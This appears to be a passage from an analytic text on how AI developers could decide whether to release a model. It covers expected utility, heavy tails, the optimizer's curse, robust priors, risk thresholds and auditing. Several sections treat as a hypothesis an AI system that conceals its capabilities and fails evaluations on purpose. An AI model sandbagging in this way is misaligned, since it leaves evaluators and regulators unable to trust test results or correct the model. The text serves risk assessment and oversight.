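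Nordhaus also questions whether the tail is heavy enough to make expected utility infinite, which depends on γ as well. If the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to cᵃ, each level of consumption contributes c^(a + 1 − γ), and the total is finite if γ is below a + 2. Expected marginal utility is finite if γ is below a + 1. Nordhaus fitted a tail to ten-year falls in output in 188 countries and concluded that the theorem would apply only if γ were about 4 or more, which is higher than people's behavior normally implies. This evidence is weaker for a global catastrophe, because the data contain no such event. For climate change, he argues that ice-core records limit warming to about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and a firm limit of this kind keeps expected utility finite.

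In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, a response to an earlier version of that critique, Weitzman (2009) accepts that a bound makes the answer finite but replies that the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the bound. As an invented example, suppose a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, and each tenfold increase in the death toll is a tenth as likely. A risk-averse developer scores each disaster as the number of deaths raised to the power 1.2.

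| Largest disaster counted | Expected deaths | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| 100 million deaths | 1.3 | 22 |
| 8 billion deaths | 1.7 | 55 |
| No limit | Infinite | Infinite |

If the benefits of release are worth 30 on the same scale, the developer should release the model with the second limit and withhold it with the third. The world's population is a natural limit on deaths, but a developer who also counted future generations would need a higher one. In this example, the chance of more than 100 million deaths is only one in a billion, which is too small for any test or past record to confirm, yet allowing for such disasters more than doubles the score.

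Nordhaus suggests a practical check, using the example of how far from a fault line to allow buildings. The analyst plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000, and sees whether the recommended distance stabilizes. A developer can likewise raise the upper bound on losses in the simulation. If the preferred action keeps changing, the decision depends on the bound, and the developer should publish the bound with the result.

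Part of the tail may cancel when the developer compares actions, because only the marginal risk affects the choice. Nordhaus notes that an asteroid nobody could deflect would not affect policy, however terrible it was. But Millner shows that the dismal theorem can still apply to the choice of policy if every available policy leaves a heavy enough tail. He finds the objection to unlimited disutility the most convincing reply to the theorem. That objection is incomplete, because a society's total utility can be unbounded even when every individual's is bounded, if a few people are extremely averse to risk.

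### The optimizer's curse

A developer who chooses the action with the highest estimated average utility also tends to overestimate that action's value, because of errors in the estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

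The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. When neighboring options differ by one standard error, the disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected because of an error in their simulation.

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that a choice may be perfectly good even though the value claimed for it is wrong. This error matters when a developer compares the best-looking way of releasing a model with withholding it, an option whose value is 0 by definition and so has no error.

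The Bayesian remedy is to *shrink* each estimate toward what the analyst expected beforehand. If the true values of three options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate again has a standard error of 1, then each option's posterior mean is half its estimate.

| Method | Value claimed for the chosen option | True value, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.20 | 0.60 |
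| Correct prior | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Prior too wide, with a standard deviation of 3 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Prior too optimistic, centered on 1 | 1.10 | 0.60 |

With the correct prior, the curse disappears, because the posterior mean is the average true value given the data, whichever option the analyst picks. Most of it returns if the prior is wrong. Shrinkage can also change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. With the correct prior, an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2 and becomes the better option.

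Simulation noise can cause the optimizer's curse even when the posterior is right. In the worked example, averaging over only 100 draws gives the difference between broad release and gated access a standard error of about $0.64 billion a year. If the two options were equally good, picking the one with the higher simulated average would overstate its value by about $0.26 billion a year on average. A value-of-information calculation picks the best action after every imagined test result, so this noise can make a worthless test look valuable. Gelman and two colleagues proposed correcting for this bias with a hierarchical model, or with simulations that estimate its size.

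Rare catastrophes make the optimizer's curse much worse. Suppose a developer compares five ways of releasing a model, each truly worth −4 because of the same 1-in-10,000 catastrophe, and simulates each with its own 4,000 draws. There is a 99.6% chance that at least one simulation contains no catastrophe, which makes that option look worth +6. Re-scoring the winner with 4,000 fresh draws removes the bias on average, but those draws also have a 67% chance of missing the catastrophe. Calculating the catastrophe's contribution exactly, instead of sampling it, gives −4 for all five.

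## Whether expected utility is the right rule when probabilities are disputed

Even a correct calculation can be the wrong basis for a release decision. The case for choosing the action with the highest expected utility rests on five premises:

1. The analysis includes every hypothesis that matters.
2. The posterior is reliable enough to decide a release.
3. The best action is the one with the highest average utility.
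4. One utility function can represent everyone affected by the decision.
5. The people who do the calculation do it honestly.

All five are open to objection, and several of the objections come with a rival rule.

### Possibilities that nobody listed

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hypotheses on a list, so an unlisted hypothesis gets none. A developer who never considered that a system might hide its capabilities would find ten failed capability tests in a row purely reassuring. More data don't fix the omission. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains that when the true theory is missing, the posterior settles on the listed theories closest to it, so it can become very narrow and still be wrong.

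One reply is to reserve some probability for whatever the list left out. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) reviews several methods for acting on a model that is probably wrong. In one, *contamination*, the analyst mixes the original distribution with a small share ε of another distribution.

In the worked example, the most harmful addition is a model that always succeeds, with p = 1. After 0 successes in 10, E[p²] is 0.0128, and broad release is better than gated access while E[p²] is below 0.0667. The share that makes the two options equal is given by

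(1 − ε) × 0.0128 + ε = 0.0667

so moving 5.5% of the probability to p = 1 shifts the choice from broad release to gated access. After 1 success, 2.9% is enough. The developer doesn't need an exact value for ε, only a view on whether it is above or below 5.5%.

The ten runs provide no evidence about that. A fixed reserve can also block every release. If the developer always keeps 6.7% of the probability at p = 1, gated access is at least as good as broad release even after a million failures. The reserve should therefore shrink when the developer does something that would probably expose a surprise, such as a staged release or an attack by outside experts who choose their own targets.

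### Whether risk estimates should decide releases

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, and it can put hacking and biological weapons on the same scale. But they argue that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. There have been few incidents to learn from, so the estimates depend on risk models and expert judgment. Companies also know what their AI models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the relevant knowledge.

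One proposal is that companies should set risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds, by working out the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. Companies should then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a system. Risk estimates can inform both steps but shouldn't settle either one alone, at least until the estimates improve.

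One reply is that any threshold implies a judgment about probability and harm. In the worked example, if the developer knew p exactly, broad release would be best for p up to 25.8%. That limit assumes a harm coefficient of 100, and with a coefficient of 1,000 it would be 8.2%. A developer who adopts 25.8% as a capability threshold still relies on the coefficient, even if nobody mentions it again.

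Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. They write that companies necessarily accept some risk when they release a model and already make the hard value judgments implicitly. So the dispute is about when to use an uncertain estimate in the decision. A company that uses it early can set its threshold before a launch depends on it, and outsiders can check a test score more easily than a probability of catastrophe. But the threshold is based on the assumptions made when it was set. If attackers become more numerous or safeguards improve, a developer who looks only at the score won't notice that the limit is out of date.

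A direct risk estimate can serve as a check on this. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company whose estimate exceeds its risk threshold could be required to notify its board or regulator, or to run more tests, instead of stopping automatically.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. A single number can hide how much is guesswork for both biological weapons and ordinary cybercrime, but their caution is more convincing for biological weapons, because analysts can check cybercrime estimates against real losses.

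### A range of priors

*Imprecise probability* replaces a single prior with a set of priors and reports the range of answers they give. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. If α and β can each take any value between 1 and 3 in a Beta(α, β) prior, the posterior mean for heads lies between 0.29 and 0.43, although the paper gives a narrower range of 0.31 to 0.38.

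HIP-LLM, a method for language models, groups related tasks, uses partial pooling within each group, and weights the groups by how often users would need them. It gives upper and lower bounds for the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure. It assumes that tasks are independent and that each begins in a new session without memory. Ten fresh runs on a simulated network might meet these assumptions, but a criminal campaign in which an AI agent carries lessons from one victim to the next would not.

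The coin's set of priors gives these results in the worked example:

| Successes in 10 | Broad release | Gated access | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.29 to 9.05 | 3.43 to 3.90 | Broad, under every prior |
| 1 | 0.48 to 7.14 | 3.05 to 3.71 | Depends on the prior |
| 2 | −4.29 to 4.29 | 2.57 to 3.43 | Depends on the prior |
| 3 | −10.00 to 0.48 | 2.00 to 3.05 | Gated, under every prior |

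With 0 or 3 successes, people who disagree about the prior can still agree on the action, provided their priors are all in the set. With 1 or 2 successes, different priors in the set lead to different actions, so the developer needs a rule for choosing an action in that case.

### Choosing by the worst prior

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a common choice that no single prior can explain. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. A second urn holds 100 balls, black and red in unknown proportion. Offered $100 for correctly guessing the color of a ball drawn at random, many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color they have to guess. If they followed a single prior, they would have to believe that black and red each have a less than even chance in the second urn, which is impossible because the two probabilities sum to 1.

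Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, model choice using a set of priors. The decision maker calculates the expected utility of each action under every prior and chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

They prove that people choose this way if their preferences meet certain conditions. Most of the conditions are standard, but two are distinctive:

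- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two bets are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is never worse. In the second urn, tossing a coin to pick the color guarantees an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.
- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two options with the same guaranteed outcome never changes which one is preferred. Standard theory requires this for mixtures with any gamble, which leaves no room for hedging.

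With the set of priors in the table, the developer would release broadly only at 0 successes, give gated access at 1 to 5, and withhold the model at 6 or more. Under the uniform prior alone, the developer would instead release broadly at 1 success and give gated access at 6.

The extra caution is not obviously worth having. At 1 success, choosing gated access loses $2.54 billion a year on average if the uniform prior is right, and gains $2.57 billion if the most pessimistic prior is right. A defender of expected utility would say that someone who finds the pessimistic prior more plausible should give it more weight, but a defender of the worst-case rule would reply that nobody has a sound basis for choosing the weights.

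The rule also depends on who may add priors to the set. If the set includes every possible prior, one of them assigns probability 1 to p = 1. Broad release then has a worst case of −90, gated access −6 and withholding 0, so the developer should withhold the model whatever the tests show. Watson and Holmes reject this extreme version because it ignores the evidence.

Judging by the worst case also does not always favor withholding. It does here because the example sets the value of withholding at 0. If attackers might soon get a similar model elsewhere, and defenders without this one would then suffer losses of 10, the worst case for withholding would be −10, and gated access, at −6, would have the best worst case.

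*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes a gentler rule, in which the decision maker gives each prior a weight but dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot between priors. Suppose the developer gives equal weight to the most optimistic and most pessimistic priors after 1 success. Broad release has a higher average expected utility than gated access, at 3.81 against 3.38. If the developer instead averages the square roots of the expected utilities, which penalizes variation, gated access scores higher, at 1.84 against 1.68.

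### Giving bad draws more weight

Watson and Holmes start from the posterior and look for the worst distribution within a certain distance of it. They measure distance by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The worst distribution turns out to have a simple form. Each posterior draw gets a weight proportional to

exp(λ × loss)

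where λ is 0 for the original posterior and grows with the distance. The analyst can therefore reuse the existing draws and just give the bad ones more weight.

Another of their methods, *conditional value at risk*, averages only the worst draws, such as the worst 10%. They apply it to a fictitious choice between funding a vaccine and continuing to treat patients as they fall ill. The vaccine has a slightly higher expected loss, but its worst outcomes are less severe, so this method favors it.

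Applied to the worked example, both methods show how much pessimism it would take to change the choice from broad release to gated access:

| Change to the analysis | After 0 successes in 10 | After 1 success in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability moved to p = 1 | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Share of draws averaged, counting from the worst | 11% | 52% |
| Extra weight for each further $10 billion of loss | 5.6 times | 2.1 times |

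Broad release is the best option at both scores under the uniform prior, but the choice is much more fragile at 1 success, where dropping the better half of the draws is enough to change it.

The main difficulty is deciding how much pessimism is reasonable. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) objects that Kullback-Leibler neighborhoods are too abstract for anyone to choose their size easily, and suggests setting limits on a quantity of interest instead. Dollars are easier to judge than a distance between distributions. A developer could decide, for example, that counting a draw 5.6 times as heavily for each extra $10 billion of loss is excessive, and keep to broad release after 0 successes.

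Reweighting also can't add a possibility that the posterior excludes, whereas contamination can. If the utility function already includes risk aversion, giving bad draws extra weight may count the same caution twice.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues want an upper limit on the probability of harm that holds even if the most popular theory is wrong. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Acting on the most worrying forecast is safe but may block nearly everything, so they consider only members whose theories are still plausible.

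The developer keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The developer then takes the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory and blocks the action if it exceeds a limit.

The same idea can be applied to expected utility. Take the earlier case with a 5% prior chance of concealment, where half of honest models are incapable. After ten failures, the chance of an honest, incapable model is 83.6%, the chance of concealment is 8.8%, and the chance of another kind of honest model is 7.6%. The test for concealment is

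8.8 / (83.6 + 8.8) = 9.5%

If the cutoff α is 9%, the concealment theory is still considered. Under that theory, broad release is worth −23.3 and gated access 0.67, so the developer should choose gated access. If α is 10%, the concealment theory is excluded and broad release is best. Broad release also has the higher average utility across all three theories, at 6.97 compared with 3.70 for gated access.

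Bengio and colleagues prove that, under this method, the committee's highest estimate has at least a 1 − δ probability of never falling below the true probability of harm, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If concealment is true and had a prior of 5%, a 90% guarantee requires α to be below 0.5%. The guarantee doesn't cover a true theory with a prior of zero, so the method still assumes that the right hypothesis is on the list.

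Bengio and colleagues' experiment shows that the guarantee can make the safeguard too cautious. A simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten options to earn rewards, but any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every option, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the method performed about as well as a safeguard that used the ordinary posterior average, and sometimes did worse on both safety and reward. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this excess caution as an open problem.

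### Fixed limits on imposed risk

Expected utility adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would benefit 300 million people by $30 a year each, or $9 billion in total. It would also expose 100,000 other people to a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of death. At $12 million a life, the 100 expected deaths count as a loss of $1.2 billion, so under expected utility the developer should release the model. The people at risk might reasonably object that they gain nothing and never agreed to the risk.

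Fixed limits give them some protection. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of plant operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The upper limit would forbid the hypothetical release however large its benefits.

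A limit can also apply to large losses. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1% chance that a release causes $10 billion or more of harm a year. After 0 successes in 10, that chance is 1.5% under broad release and practically zero under gated access. The developer would have to choose gated access, which lowers expected utility from $8.72 billion to $3.87 billion a year. Supporters of the limit have to believe that avoiding a 1.5% chance of serious harm is worth the $4.85 billion difference, or that the $8.72 billion estimate deserves little trust.

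Fixed limits also involve value judgments, and regulators have made very different ones. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British rule on transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly chance of 1 in a million, while a Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels allows 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically analyzed costs and benefits.

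A nuclear limit on individual risk would work badly for AI because a plant endangers mainly its neighbors, while a model can affect everyone. A yearly risk of 1 in a million for each of 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths a year, so a global technology also needs a limit on total risk. Some regulators make such limits stricter for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear rule requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times less likely.

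The number of hazards or systems that each limit covers also matters. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, but later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If each of 20 AI models were allowed to add a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of disaster, the total could reach about 1 in 500.

The strongest objection to fixed limits is that they can forbid a release that would save more lives than would be lost. Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators should consider benefits when they set a limit, even if companies can't appeal to benefits when applying it. Setting a fixed limit then means weighing benefits against harms in advance for a whole class of cases. This works well when the cases are similar, but badly for a model whose benefits are far from typical.

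A developer can also combine the two methods by ruling out every option that breaks a limit and choosing the one with the highest expected utility among the rest. This protects people from extreme risks without ignoring benefits, but it doesn't obtain their consent, and nobody can ask 8 billion people individually. Public consultation is a partial substitute. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits, because the companies don't bear most of the harm.

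Some losses also may not belong on one scale. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI risks include economic damage, deaths, loss of public trust and violations of rights. To use a utility function, the developer has to decide how much each kind of loss counts relative to the others. Setting a separate limit for each kind avoids that decision, but the developer still needs a way to choose between two options that each stay within one limit and exceed another.

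### Precaution

Under a precautionary rule, a developer must guard against serious harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. The mild form of this rule is consistent with expected utility, because safeguards with small drawbacks, such as the ones Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4, can be worthwhile even when the probability of harm is very low.

The strict form requires the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. If "safe" meant being 95% sure that p is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 runs without a success. After only ten such runs, the developer could not release the model, even though broad release has the highest expected utility under the uniform prior.

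The case for a strict rule is strongest when a mistake would be permanent, as with releasing open weights, and when people disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be. Expected utility then gives no stable answer, because the result changes with the largest loss the analyst chooses to count. Another reason for a strict rule is that the developer has the best access to the model, so it is usually in the best position to produce the evidence.

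A strict precautionary rule must specify what level of danger triggers it. If any imaginable catastrophe is enough, no powerful model can be released. If the catastrophe has to be credible, someone must judge how probable it is, which is the estimate the rule was meant to avoid. The rule also gives no clear guidance when every option could do serious harm. For example, withholding a model that finds software flaws might leave hospitals and power grids open to attackers who have another such model.

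### Small adjustments that change the answer

A company that wants to release a model can choose inputs that favor release. Suppose the model in the worked example succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, which makes gated access the best option. The developer then makes three adjustments:

- It lowers the mean of the prior from 50% to 45%.
- It lowers the harm coefficient from 100 to 93.
- It raises the estimated leakage from gated access from 10% to 12%.

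No single change would alter the choice, and each would be easy to defend. Together they put broad release ahead by 3.26 to 3.19.

Koessler and colleagues recognize this incentive. A risk threshold set in advance stops a company from deciding afterward that a high risk is acceptable, but it gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest involving a wider range of outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate different stages of an attack so that nobody controls the total. In the second approach, each assessor has to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, because otherwise multiplying the estimates can understate the risk.

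People can cheat under any procedure, but explicit numbers give critics something to check. A critic can redo the worked example with a harm coefficient of 100, but has no similar way to test a statement that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. But a page of calculations can also make a convenient guess look scientific.

*Advance registration* removes some of the opportunities. Before the test, the developer would publish its priors, its utilities and the action it will take at each score. Choosing the analysis after seeing the data can change the answer a great deal, as happened in the laboratory trial with novices.

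A developer that registers its inputs before the official test can still choose a favorable prior, or run the test privately first and register whatever inputs give the result it wants. An outside group could prevent the second tactic by running the official test on new tasks. If a developer learns something after registration that justifies changing the inputs, such as a new attack technique, it should publish the results under both the old and new inputs.

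Outside reviewers could counter favorable priors by choosing the range of inputs themselves. The developer would then have to show that its preferred action is best throughout that range, or explain why it should go ahead anyway. In the adjusted example, a reviewer who varied the harm coefficient between 90 and 110 would find that the choice changes at about 94. But a regulator who expects to be blamed for a disaster, and not for a useful model that is never released, has an incentive to choose a range that is too pessimistic.

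The reviewers must also be independent. Ziosi and colleagues describe "external" assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating auditors assigned by a regulator, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. It also recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected, and that audit findings expire when the system changes.

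Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Auditors depend more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. An outside reviewer can therefore challenge a prior that the developer has published, but can't yet be sure that the developer has disclosed every test result.
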